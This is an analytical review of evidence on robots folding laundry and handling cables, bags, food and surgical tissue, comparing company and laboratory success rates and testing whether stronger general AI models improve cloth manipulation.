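Figure's text gives 9% for the last result, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The interval for 237 out of 420 is 52% to 61%, so the gap between the two policies is too large to be luck. However, the gap overstates what Index adds over common practice. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the comparison policy learned the chores from random starting weights, whereas most robot policies, including Figure's previous one, start from a model already trained on images and text. Such a baseline would probably have done better than 8%.

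Figure's 56% is for whole chores, so it isn't directly comparable with Sunday's 99.1% per garment. If each fold is independent, a robot that folds a towel with probability $p$ finishes a set of four with probability $p^4$. Figure's 62% per set therefore corresponds to about 89% per towel, compared with Sunday's 99% per garment. At Sunday's rate, a robot would finish a set of four 96% of the time.

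Time limits explain some of the remaining gap. Figure allowed three minutes per towel. More than a tenth of Sunday's successful folds took longer than that, so the same limit would have lowered its success rate to below 90%. The comparison is rough, since a towel is quicker to fold than a blouse and Figure's robot also had to walk to the basket. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) noted that four towels took a little over five minutes in Figure's video, well inside the limit.

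Figure also stopped any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety and counted it as a failure. The company set aside its test toys, towels and bedding beforehand, then used an AI model followed by human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. It ran the evaluation blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026). The towels had no set starting position.

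"Zero-shot" here means only that the homes and objects were new. Engineers had already trained the robot on each of the three chores in other places, with a separate version of the model for each chore. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. That seems too strong, because a policy that only replayed what it had learned elsewhere would have had trouble making 94 unfamiliar beds. A better objection is that a rented house stocked with the company's own towels is easier to work in than a house where someone lives.

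Adcock also stressed that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. With about 14 attempts per home and a 56% success rate, this was almost certain unless the robot couldn't do the task at all in some home. The result rules out a home where every attempt failed, but it is weak evidence that the successes were spread evenly across homes.

Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, needed recordings from the place where it would work. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached on its own site, with half as much task-specific training data. This is the most relevant result for judging how much effort adaptation takes.

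### Napkins and towels at work

Folding is much easier for robots in commercial laundries than in homes. The items are alike, the table doesn't move, and the owner spreads any set-up cost over many thousands of folds.

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, announced its DYNA-1 model in spring 2025 with a 24-hour run. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), a pair of arms folded more than 700 napkins to restaurant standard without human intervention, with a success rate above 99.4%, at 60% of human speed. That is about 29 napkins an hour. The Wilson interval for a 99.4% success rate on 700 attempts is 98.5% to 99.8%, much the same as Sunday's, but Dyna's attempts were all on one kind of item, at one station, in one day.

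Dyna stressed endurance more than success rate. According to RoboticsTomorrow (2025), the company said other robot models often run into errors they cannot recover from after an hour or two, and level off at around 80% on complex tasks. A robot that fails one fold in a hundred and puts the napkin aside loses 1% of its output, but if it jams and waits for help, it may lose the rest of the night's output. A day of unattended operation can distinguish these two cases, which a success rate per fold cannot.

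Dyna's robots now work in hotels, laundries and other businesses for up to 16 hours a day, folding laundry and napkins and packing textiles, according to the German technology news site heise. The success rate of over 99% that heise quotes comes from Dyna's internal tests, not from customers' sites.

Gobano's 99.5% figure comes from a French industrial laundry, where its robot picked towels out of a heap with pincers and folded them over an 18-hour shift, at 68% of a worker's throughput. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, reports that it did so without human help. The company credits much of this to the robot's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. Its founder, Ziad Khoury, wrote in a post that DeGeurin quotes that the robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there". This suggests that the 99.5% counts towels that were eventually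 folded, rather than successful first tries. A laundry cares about the final result, and the time spent on retries is reflected in the throughput figure.

Epoch AI, a research group, says most robots are three to ten times slower than people but argues that long working hours make up for much of the difference. Dyna's and Gobano's robots are faster than most, taking roughly 1.7 and 1.5 times as long as a person.

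### Robots on sale, and who is steering them

Households can already order folding robots, though there is much less evidence of how well they work. In February 2026, Weave Robotics of San Francisco introduced Isaac 0, a stationary robot offered for a monthly subscription. It plugs into an ordinary socket and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). At Memo's pace, that would be a load of 13 to 39 garments. The time per load doesn't show how many garments will need refolding. By July, Weave was taking pre-orders for a second model, Isaac 1, at $8,000, according to Morgan's *Forget the LG CLOiD* (2026).

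Other companies advertise longer lists of skills, which show only that a robot has done each task at least once. The maker of a robot called Taku says it can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves (ABC News, *Meet Taku*, 2026). A San Francisco company is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service (Frandino, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, 2026).

NEO, made by the company 1X, is the robot that depends most openly on people. 1X sells it with scheduled sessions in which a remote expert guides the robot through tasks it does not yet know, according to *Sunday's Managed Home Data Flywheel*, by the investment research firm Sacra. In some demonstrations of laundry and other chores, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot. A robot sold with remote help can be a sensible product, because the customer gets folded clothes and the company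 gets recordings of its own robot in a real home, the kind of data that Figure and Sunday spend heavily to collect by other means.

Remote control makes videos of home robots nearly worthless as evidence of autonomy unless the company states who was in control. It also has drawbacks that a success rate doesn't show. Each hour of full remote control takes an hour of paid work, and a stranger sees the inside of the house. Robots can fall anywhere between NEO's guided sessions and Memo's 0.2%, and the natural way to compare them is by the share of time they spend under remote control. Sunday's 99.8% figure is best used for this comparison.

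### What outside groups measure

Every success rate so far in this section comes from the company that built the robot. Outside groups can't test Memo or Figure's humanoid without the makers' cooperation, so they test models they can download. The most common is π0, whose weights Physical Intelligence has released.

In Midea's four-garment test, π0 succeeded 76% of the time, and in the Tsinghua and AgiBot fleet experiment, a fine-tuned π0 folded 65% of T-shirts that started flat. The same teams reported higher rates, 92.5% and 98.3%, for models or training methods they had developed, so the builders were again measuring their own work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reports 90% for a folding recipe it published.

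The gap between 65% and 99% doesn't measure how much companies exaggerate, because π0 dates from 2024 and the two teams gave it far less folding practice than Sunday gave ACT-2. The teams also had no reason to get the best out of π0, since a weak baseline makes a paper look stronger. Their tests show what a competent laboratory gets from a public model after modest work, which is useful to somebody planning to build a folding robot but not to somebody thinking of buying Memo.

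The closest thing to a neutral test is still the 2024 competition in Yokohama, where even the winner achieved much less coverage than laboratories had reported for their own systems. The competition predates all the models in this section and tested only one grasp, so it isn't direct evidence about ACT-2, but it is a good reason to expect somewhat worse results when someone other than the developer runs the test.

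An outside group could check Sunday's claim quickly by bringing its own clothes to homes of its choosing. At most two failures in 124 attempts would show, at 95% confidence, that Memo folds more than 95% of garments. A robot with a true success rate of 99.1% would pass this test about nine times in ten, and one with a rate of 95% would pass about one time in 20. The folding would take just under five hours at Memo's average speed. Spreading the attempts over enough homes would take more work than the folding, but even a dozen households would be more informative than another company video.

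### Results by setting

The two π0 rows come from tests by Su and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. The times in the Su row count each failure as five minutes.

| Robot or model | Setting | Attempts | Success | Speed | Human help | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-2, July 2026 | New homes, nine garment types | 785 garments | 99.1% | 2:19 per garment | None | Annotators trained by Sunday |
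| ACT-2, autumn 2026 | 20 families' homes | 1,860 garments in 121 sessions | No rate published | Not published | Remote control for 0.2% of task time | Sunday |
| Helix 2.5, towels | 30 rented homes | 140 sets of four | 62% of sets | Just over 5 minutes per set in one video | Any safety intervention counted as a failure | Figure |
| Helix 2.5, all chores | 30 rented homes | 420 chores | 56% of chores | Limits of 1 to 3 minutes per item | Same rule | Figure |
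| DYNA-1 | One napkin station, 24 hours | More than 700 napkins | Above 99.4% | 60% of a person's | None | Dyna |
| Gobano's robot | French industrial laundry | One 18-hour shift | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's | None | Gobano |
| π0 | Laboratory, garments from a basket | 80 garments | 76% | 2:26 per garment | None | Su and colleagues, as a baseline |
| π0, fine-tuned | Laboratory, T-shirts already flat | 120 shirts | 65% | About 40 seconds per fold | None | Yu and colleagues, as a starting point |

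## Do the same methods work on cables, bags, food and tissue?

Since 2025, the kind of training that taught robots to fold clothes has also taught them to thread shoelaces, replace bin bags, peel vegetables and cut the ducts of pig gallbladders. Most of these results are weaker than the ones for clothes. Success rates are usually lower, several teams don't say how many attempts their rates are based on, and few tested the robot on new objects or in new places.

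### Why shirts are forgiving

A folding robot can usually try again. If it drops a sleeve, the shirt is no worse off, and the high success rates that Sunday and Gobano report both include such retries. Retrying helps less when a mistake damages the object. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt ruins the object with probability $d$. If the robot keeps trying until it either succeeds or ruins the object, its chance of success $S$ is

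$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

The term with $S$ on the right covers attempts that fail without damage and leave the robot where it started. As an illustration, take a robot that succeeds in 80% of single attempts:

| Chance that a failed attempt ruins the object | Success on one step | Success on ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
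| 5% | 99% | 88% |
| 50% | 89% | 31% |
| 100% | 80% | 11% |

The skill that makes a robot excellent at laundry would not make it a competent surgeon. Mistakes with food and tissue are harder to undo than mistakes with laundry. A cut is permanent, so a slice that is too thick stays that way. Pressing dough badly changes the shape the robot has to work from next, and living tissue can tear or bleed.

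Cables usually survive mishandling, but they push back. Bending a cable of length $\ell$ into an arc of radius $R$ stores the energy

$$U = \frac{B\,\ell}{2R^2}$$

where $B$ is the cable's resistance to bending. Halving the radius stores four times as much energy, and the cable releases it by springing straight when the grip loosens. A sleeve mostly stays where the robot lays it, whereas a plug on a stiff cable can twist out of line on its way to the socket.

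Force therefore matters more with these objects than with laundry. Folding mostly requires knowing where a hem lies, which a camera can show. But a camera can't directly show how hard a gripper is pulling on a blood vessel or whether a plug has caught on the rim of a socket, and the gripper often blocks the view at that moment.

### The Robot Olympics

One of the broadest tests of whether the folding methods transfer came in December 2025. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks he expected to be hard for robots, with bronze, silver and gold versions in five categories. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes fine-tuning a model based on π0.6 for these tasks, most of them with under nine hours of new data.

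On average, the resulting policies succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through the task. A comparison model, which started from an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. This is a fairer baseline than Figure's, which was trained on its chores from random weights. The company didn't state how many attempts it made. It described the policies as often inconsistent and said it had not done everything it could to raise their success rates.

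Holson had thought robots would need a sense of force to turn a key and spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots have no such sense, and he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

### Harder work with clothes

The gold-medal laundry task was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it because its gripper is too wide to fit inside a sleeve. It attempted the silver-medal task instead, turning a sock inside out, which the robot learned from about eight hours of data. It also trained a policy to fold a T-shirt that started inside out. That fold took about twenty times as long as it takes a person, according to Rivière and Denain's (2026) review for Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works*.

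By April 2026 the company's general π0.7 model could do the T-shirt task without task-specific post-training. Ai and colleagues scored each attempt out of seven, with one point each for fetching the shirt, turning out the body, turning out each sleeve, folding it, placing it on the pile and positioning it correctly. π0.7 scored nearly as well as a policy fine-tuned for this task alone. The task was in its training data, though, so the result shows that one model can hold many skills but gives little evidence of whether it can learn new ones.

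Robots are further behind on buttons and sewing. Physical Intelligence's robots fold shirts that somebody has already buttoned, according to Rivière and Denain. Generalist's model learned to open a zip from a single demonstration, but fastening one is harder because the robot has to join the two ends first. The closest example to robot sewing that Rivière and Denain mention is an embroidery demonstration by the Chinese firm Tars, and they advise scepticism because the only evidence is commercial videos. Garment factories would need much more than embroidery, since a robot would have to keep two loose layers of cloth aligned while a needle joins them, and crooked seams have to be unpicked.

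### Cables and shoelaces

The strongest claim about cables comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL, which says the humanoid robots in its factory push connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain single this out because the connectors are attached to flexible cables that twist and sag. CATL has not published a trial count, and there is no evidence that the robots could handle an unfamiliar plug, though they may never need to on a production line.

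Other work on cables used easier versions of the problem. One laboratory system inserted four types of connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each, but the connectors were rigid. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, where the sockets are easy to reach. When Rivière and Denain wrote in February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, where it would have to route them through narrow gaps it could barely see.

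Precise tasks such as lacing a shoe can require a lot of extra training. The lace has to pass through a hole a few millimetres wide, and its tip bends when it touches the edge. Google DeepMind trained a robot on 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task and 3,000 of a messier version. It succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did better. Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GR-RL*, started with a VLA that imitated people and succeeded in 45.7% of attempts. They raised that in three stages:

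1. They removed bad moments from the demonstrations. Even experienced operators miss the hole and hesitate, and a policy that copies everything copies that too. The team cut successful recordings at the points where the operator had to retry and treated the part before each cut as a failed attempt. From these, a second network learned to estimate progress through the task. The team dropped stretches where the estimate fell sharply, and success rose to 61.6%.
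2. They added a mirrored copy of the data, swapping left and right in the images, movements and instructions. Success rose to 72.7%.
3. The robot practised. Adding random wobbles to the wrist rarely helps when the task requires millimetre precision, so the team varied the noise from which the policy generates each movement. In the sleeve example earlier, the starting noise determined which sleeve the robot folded first. Here, a small extra network learned which starting noise leads to a threaded lace. Success rose to 83.3%.

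Li and colleagues don't say how many attempts these rates are based on. In training, the robot was rewarded for passing the lace through the correct eyelet and putting it down. If the 83.3% is also a rate per eyelet, the chance of threading six in a row is about a third. The robot retried when it dropped the lace or missed the hole. It handled shoes of several colours and sizes, but the team doesn't give a separate result for unfamiliar shoes.

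### Bags and bedding

A bin bag is thin and slippery, and its two sides cling together. In early 2026, robots could do only parts of the job of taking out the rubbish. Tesla's Optimus picked up a bag that was already tied and dropped it in an outdoor bin. A one-armed robot from Loki Robotics carried bags out of buildings by lift at about a tenth of human speed, but it couldn't close a bag.

π0.7 went further. In the test by Ai and colleagues, it had to take a bin from under a sink, remove the old bag, fit a new one and put the bin back. They scored it out of 12:

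| Stage | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bin out | 3 | Opening the cabinet (2), moving the bin onto the floor (1) |
| Remove the old bag | 3 | Freeing the corners, lifting the bag out, setting it down |
| Fit the new bag | 3 | Picking it up, opening it, stretching it round the rim |
| Put the bin back | 3 | Returning the bin (2), closing the cabinet (1) |

Half of the points are for moving rigid objects, so a robot that never touched a bag could still score 50%. The scoring doesn't cover tying the bag or carrying it outdoors. The result was close to that of a policy specialised for the job, but it measures average progress rather than success rate.

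The same model put two shirts into a paper grocery bag on a robot that had supplied no data for this task. The demonstrations came from small two-armed robots, which held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. The test robot had a single, longer arm, and the model lowered the shirts in from above. Ai and colleagues found that earlier versions of the model did much worse at this task.

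In a harder bag task from the Robot Olympics, the robot had to pull a dog-waste bag over its gripper, pick up a pretend dropping and turn the bag inside out around it. Physical Intelligence considers separating the edges of the bag extremely difficult, but its robot managed the task.

Bed-making has the best evidence outside clothes folding. In Figure's test in unfamiliar rented homes, the humanoid made the bed in 67% of its attempts. Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 model also made beds in unfamiliar homes, after training on data from about 104 other homes, though Rivière and Denain note that it often didn't succeed on the first try. A duvet is large and heavy, but like a shirt, it isn't damaged by failed attempts.

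### Food and dough

π0.7 can peel courgettes, cucumbers and carrots and cut a courgette into slices. Ai and colleagues again reported progress scores. Peeling was worth up to nine points, four of them for the share of the skin removed and three for scraping the peelings into the bin. Slicing was worth three, including one for thin, even slices. Peeling tolerates retries because the robot can go back over a missed strip. Slicing doesn't, so it would be more useful to know how often the slices came out even than how much of the task the robot finished.

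Peeling an orange requires more control of force, because pressing too hard bursts the fruit. Physical Intelligence's gripper couldn't do it, so the company gave the robot a tool and didn't count the result as a success under Holson's rules.

Robots have cooked in many demonstrations, but none has made a complete ordinary meal. Zippy, a pair of robot arms used by professional chefs, cooks meat on a hot plate at about 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots have made omelettes, fried shrimp and assembled a peanut butter sandwich. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no general-purpose robot that had made pasta or a salad, or had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. They point out that timing errors in cooking are unrecoverable.

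Two months later, Ai and colleagues showed an easier way to teach a new kitchen task. A person talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model to give those instructions in the person's place. The robot learned a new sequence this way, but each step involved moving a solid object.

None of these demonstrations includes dough. A dough-shaping robot would have to predict how far the dough spreads under each press, and it couldn't restore the original lump as easily as a folding robot can shake out a shirt.

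### Living tissue and animal organs

Surgeons already operate through robots, so the question in this field is how much the robot does by itself. In July 2026, for example, surgeons removed gallbladders from live pigs by controlling humanoid robots (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*).

SRT-H, which Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical presented in July 2025, controlled its own movements. It has two networks. One uses the camera images to produce an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction, and the other turns the instruction into movements. According to The Robot Report, SRT-H learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, and the procedure consisted of 17 tasks in sequence, including finding the correct ducts and arteries, gripping them, placing clips and cutting with scissors.

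SRT-H completed the chain on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, and the lower end of the Wilson interval for its success rate is 68%. It succeeded partly because it could notice a poor grip and try again before it cut. The organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* notes that the system still had routine help from people.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean team's work on live rabbits. The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing a rabbit's appendix, using four rabbits. They trained a policy that turns noise into short chunks of movement, much as the folding policies do, and ran it on two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. It completed the operation in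 three of them, which is compatible with a true success rate between 30% and 95%.

The surgeon supervised the robot and told it when to move to the next phase of the operation. The team had trained a program to recognise the phases from video, but it failed with the camera used in the live operations. Yee and colleagues therefore don't claim full autonomy.

Their work also shows how precise a robot must be with tissue. In an early version, the sensor for the instrument's depth reported about a third of a second late, while the sensors for its angle reported almost at once, so the recordings paired each angle with an outdated depth. The uncorrected depth was off by only 2.7 millimetres on average, which would hardly matter when handling a shirt. But in a simulator, a policy trained on corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts, compared with 19% for one trained on uncorrected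 recordings. The team also found that designs with lower prediction error on recordings tended to behave less safely in the simulator, which strengthens the case against judging a policy by its prediction error.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) used 160 demonstrations to train a robot arm to grab the thread after each stitch, pull it and release it, as a surgeon's assistant does. Four policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of attempts, and here too, all of them failed mostly by misjudging depth. The best, π0, completed 92% of stitches in a live trial alongside a surgeon.

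The clearest test on new materials comes from *SurgVIL* (2026), which trained robots on a needle task and tried each policy 20 times on a practice pad, on pig liver and gallbladder, and on chicken breast with fake blood. The policies included ACT, a small policy without robot pretraining, and GR00T-H, a VLA for medical robots.

| Policy and training data | Practice pad | Pig organs | Chicken breast |
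|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, 500 robot demonstrations | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| ACT, 1,000 robot demonstrations | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ACT, 500 robot demonstrations and 500 from surgical video | 85% | 50% | 20% |
| π0, 500 robot demonstrations | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| GR00T-H, 500 robot demonstrations | 95% | 40% | 20% |

Doubling the number of robot demonstrations did not improve success on real tissue, but adding the same number of examples from surgical videos instead raised success on pig organs from 1 in 20 attempts to 10 in 20. This matches the finding for clothes that the variety of data matters more than the amount. The study's best variant, also trained with video, succeeded 65% of the time on pig organs and 40% on chicken.

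π0's pretraining, which included a lot of laundry, seems to have been little help here. It managed two successes on pig organs, against one for ACT and eight for GR00T-H. With 20 attempts each, the gap between two and eight could still be chance.

### Touch, and models of how things deform

Touch sensors help most when the robot's own fingers hide the object. In *Precise Robotic Needle-Threading with Tactile Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a gripper with touch sensors in its fingers ran along a thread twice to find the loose end. A policy trained in simulation then used touch to guide that end into the needle's eye.

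Touch can also improve the data from which a robot learns how objects behave. In *Deform360*, Fu and Konidaris recorded people squeezing, stretching, folding and twisting 198 everyday objects, including ropes, fabrics and plush toys, with hand-held grippers that sense pressure. They filmed ten interactions per object from 41 directions. The dataset's 215 hours are the combined footage from every camera, and the handling itself lasted about 5.7 hours. That is far less than the thousands of hours behind folding policies, but it covers a much wider range of materials than most deformable-object datasets.

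When Fu and Konidaris tracked points on each object with cameras alone, the error was about five times larger than with cameras and touch, because the grippers hid the parts that were deforming most. But a network trained to predict from video whether a gripper was touching the object was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Video therefore contains much of the information about contact, though not about its force.

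They used the recordings to compare dynamics models, which predict how an object will move in response to a robot's action. A planner can try out many movements in the model and carry out the one that ends closest to the goal, whereas a folding policy goes straight from images to movements. Some models represent the object as a cloud of particles, and others generate video of what will happen next.

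Particle models with built-in physics did best when trained on a single recording. On objects that were absent from training, a video model pretrained on a large amount of other footage produced more accurate images, but its longer predictions often did not follow the robot's commands. In a preliminary demonstration in another laboratory, the team used a particle model to move real objects with a robot arm, but reported no success rate. It left out the video model because video models are more sensitive to surroundings that look different from their training footage, and because it is hard to score a generated video by how close the object is to the goal. With particles, a program can measure that distance directly.

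### How much has carried over

| Task | Best result | Attempts | New objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in flexible cables (CATL) | 99% | Not published | No evidence |
| Threading a shoelace (Li and colleagues) | 83.3% | Not published | Several shoes, no separate result |
| Robot Olympics (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | Not published | Not reported |
| Making a bed (Figure) | 67% | 140 | 30 new homes |
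| Changing a bin bag, peeling and slicing (Ai and colleagues) | Progress scores only | Not published | Tasks already in the training data |
| Clipping and cutting around a gallbladder (SRT-H) | 100% | 8 | Eight different organs |
| Removing a rabbit's appendix (Yee and colleagues) | 75%, with a surgeon choosing the phase | 4 | Four new animals |
| Needle task on pig organs (*SurgVIL*) | 65% | 20 | Real tissue, compared with a practice pad |

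The same methods have carried over well, in the modest sense that they improve with scale. Imitation learning, action chunking (predicting a short sequence of movements at once) and practice on the robot have produced working policies for laces, bags, vegetables and organs, usually with a few hundred demonstrations or a few hours of data.

The zero-shot version has much less support. Figure's result on beds is the only one in the table with a success rate from more than 100 attempts in new places, and it involves cloth rather than cables, bags, food or tissue. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

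The strongest version of the claim, that each new kind of task needs only a little extra data, is best supported by the Robot Olympics, where pretraining raised progress from 9% to 72%. Nine hours of data produced a policy that works about half the time. Sunday needed thousands of hours of testing, on top of its pretraining, to reach 99% with clothes, and a robot doing cutting or surgery would have to reach that rate with far fewer chances to retry.

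## Do more capable general AI models handle cloth better?

Engineers can use scale to improve folding robots in two ways. They can collect more recordings of robots and people handling clothes, which accounts for much of the progress so far. They can also use a stronger general AI model trained mostly on text, images and code, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If cloth handling improved whenever general models did, robots would benefit from every new release without any new recordings.

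Vision-language-action policies are a poor test of whether more capable general models handle cloth better, because engineers train the underlying model on so much additional robot data. In the one comparison so far, the GigaAI experiment by Ye and colleagues, the policy built on the smallest of three general models was the only one that ever folded a shirt. Researchers run a cleaner test by having a general model write code to control a robot, without any robot training for the task.

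### Controlling a robot by writing code

One large test of this kind comes from Tsinghua University, the company Einsia.AI and several other groups. In November 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboUniverse-10K*, turned videos of real robots into 10,807 simulated tasks and held back 500 for testing. Each attempt works like this:

1. The model receives a short instruction in plain English and a description of the robot, including its joints, their limits and the number of commands allowed.
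2. It requests colour pictures from a fixed camera and from a camera on each wrist, along with the current joint positions. It gets no depth readings and no list of where the objects are.
3. It writes a Python program that plans a movement. The robot accepts only joint positions, so the program also has to calculate which joint angles will bring a gripper to a given spot.
4. The simulated robot carries out a batch of commands, at 15 or 20 a second in typical tasks, and returns new pictures. Simulated time stops while the model reasons or writes code.
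5. The model looks at the pictures, corrects its program and continues until it declares the task finished or runs out of commands. The usual limit is 3,000 commands, or about three minutes of movement.
6. A separate program, hidden from the model, measures where everything ended up and returns a pass or a fail. It typically checks about six conditions, and all of them have to hold.

The model can repeat a movement that went wrong, but it can't reset the scene or practise beforehand.

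### A large gain everywhere except cloth

Liu and colleagues tested 11 models. Seven succeeded in 10% of the tasks or fewer, mostly because they could not get a stable grip. Of the other four, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 85.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 76.8%, GPT-6 Astra in 54.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 49.4%.

The stronger two of these four models had success rates 35 to 38 percentage points higher than the weaker two on pick-and-place, assembly and tool use. On cloth the difference was 3 points, and all four models succeeded between 28% and 41% of the time. All four failed a task in which the robot had to fold a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded the towel diagonally, Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol left the layers misaligned.

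The benchmark's main results don't show this, because its two "deformable" categories improved about as much as everything else. The cloth averages below follow from the four models' overall cloth rate of 36% and the 3-point gain.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 52% | 81% | 29 |
| Deformable and material, one arm (68 tasks) | 38% | 73% | 35 |
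| Deformable and transfer, two arms (78 tasks) | 47% | 76% | 28 |
| Cloth only | About 35% | About 38% | 3 |

The one-armed category contains 20 wiping, 14 stirring and seven pouring tasks, but only seven that involve folding or spreading. In the two-armed category, 33 of the 78 tasks are transfers such as pouring. Wiping a board needs steady contact, but the exact shape of the wiper hardly matters. Neither category is a good test of whether a model can fold laundry.

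### How much the cloth result can bear

Liu and colleagues don't state how many of the 500 tasks involve cloth, but their other figures suggest a maximum of roughly 40. GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least 59% of the cloth tasks overall and 19 of the 78 two-armed tasks in the deformable category. If it also failed at least 59% of the cloth tasks within that category, at most about 32 of the 78 involved cloth. The estimate of 40 also includes the seven one-armed folding and spreading tasks.

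With 40 tasks, each pair of models made 80 attempts at cloth, so a 3-point gain is two or three extra successes. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the true gain runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 18. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish no improvement from a modest one, but it does show that cloth gained much less than pick-and-place.

The strict checker probably explains some failures. In a lid-placing task, GPT-6.2 Astra left the lid 6 mm off-centre when the limit was 2 mm. In the camera image, the result looked almost identical to a success. A towel with slightly misaligned layers could fail the same way, but a diagonal fold or a crumpled heap would fail any reasonable test.

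The robot also had no force sensing, and in a button-pressing task three of the four leading models pushed the button past its mechanical limit. Force sensing matters less for folding, since Physical Intelligence's robots lack it too and fold shirts well.

Ten human experts checked every test task, and a reference program had to complete each one reliably, so the tasks are possible in the simulator. But the coding agent that wrote the reference program had also built the scene, so it could adapt the program's movements to that exact piece of simulated fabric. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes are simplified and don't yet faithfully capture how complex objects behave.

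### The same kind of model with other cloth

Other experiments help distinguish the model's ability from the quirks of one benchmark. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), general models tried to fold clothes with a tool that pinches the fabric at two points and puts it down somewhere else. The model only had to choose the points on a picture. Across four models, the clothes ended up folded in 3 of 20 episodes in one set and 2 of 20 in another. A person choosing the points with the same tool succeeded in four of five attempts.

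The tool was therefore good enough, but the models chose the wrong place to pinch. In most failed episodes with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the model aimed its first pinch at the very tip of the sleeve, and the fingers closed without catching any cloth.

The best evidence that stronger models can help comes from a test with a real towel. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave general models ready-made tools for seeing and moving, and tested them in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. They also built RPG, a system in which AI agents practise in simulation for 15 rounds, find out why attempts failed and rewrite the shared tools. The models' parameters don't change.

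| Model | Simulated towel | Real towel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with RPG's tools | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On the real towel, GPT-6 Astra Pro outperformed Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same tools, by a margin too large to be chance. Yet the same GPT model never folded the simulated towel, at least partly because the criteria were stricter. In simulation, matching corners had to lie within 5 cm of each other, the towel had to cover 42% to 58% of its original area, and the height of the layers was limited. The real towel only had to cover 40% to 60% of its original area and have roughly parallel sides. It also lay flat at the start, so the task did not include untangling it, which is harder.

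Practice also helped in *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), where a coding agent built a rough simulation of a workspace from a photograph, invented its own exercises there, and wrote a toolbox of robot skills. The agent then had five trials on the real robot, about ten minutes in all, to correct the toolbox. Afterward it folded a towel in half in eight of ten attempts, while the same model writing code without practice never succeeded.

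Hu and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.5 with the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which raised success at scanning barcodes from 67% to 82%, but they didn't repeat the comparison with towels. When they let a model choose every movement instead of writing a program in advance, the robot spent over 50 times longer waiting for the model's responses than moving. RoboUniverse leaves out this delay by stopping the clock during the wait.

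### How a computer simulates cloth

A cloth simulator represents fabric as a mesh of points joined into small triangles. In its simplest form, it adds up the forces on each point and applies Newton's second law:

$$m\,\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{stretch}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{bend}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{contact}} + m\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $m$ is the point's mass, $\mathbf{a}$ its acceleration and $\mathbf{g}$ gravity. The contact force includes friction with the table, the gripper and other layers of the same cloth. The program uses the acceleration to update every point's position over a tiny time step, then recalculates the forces.

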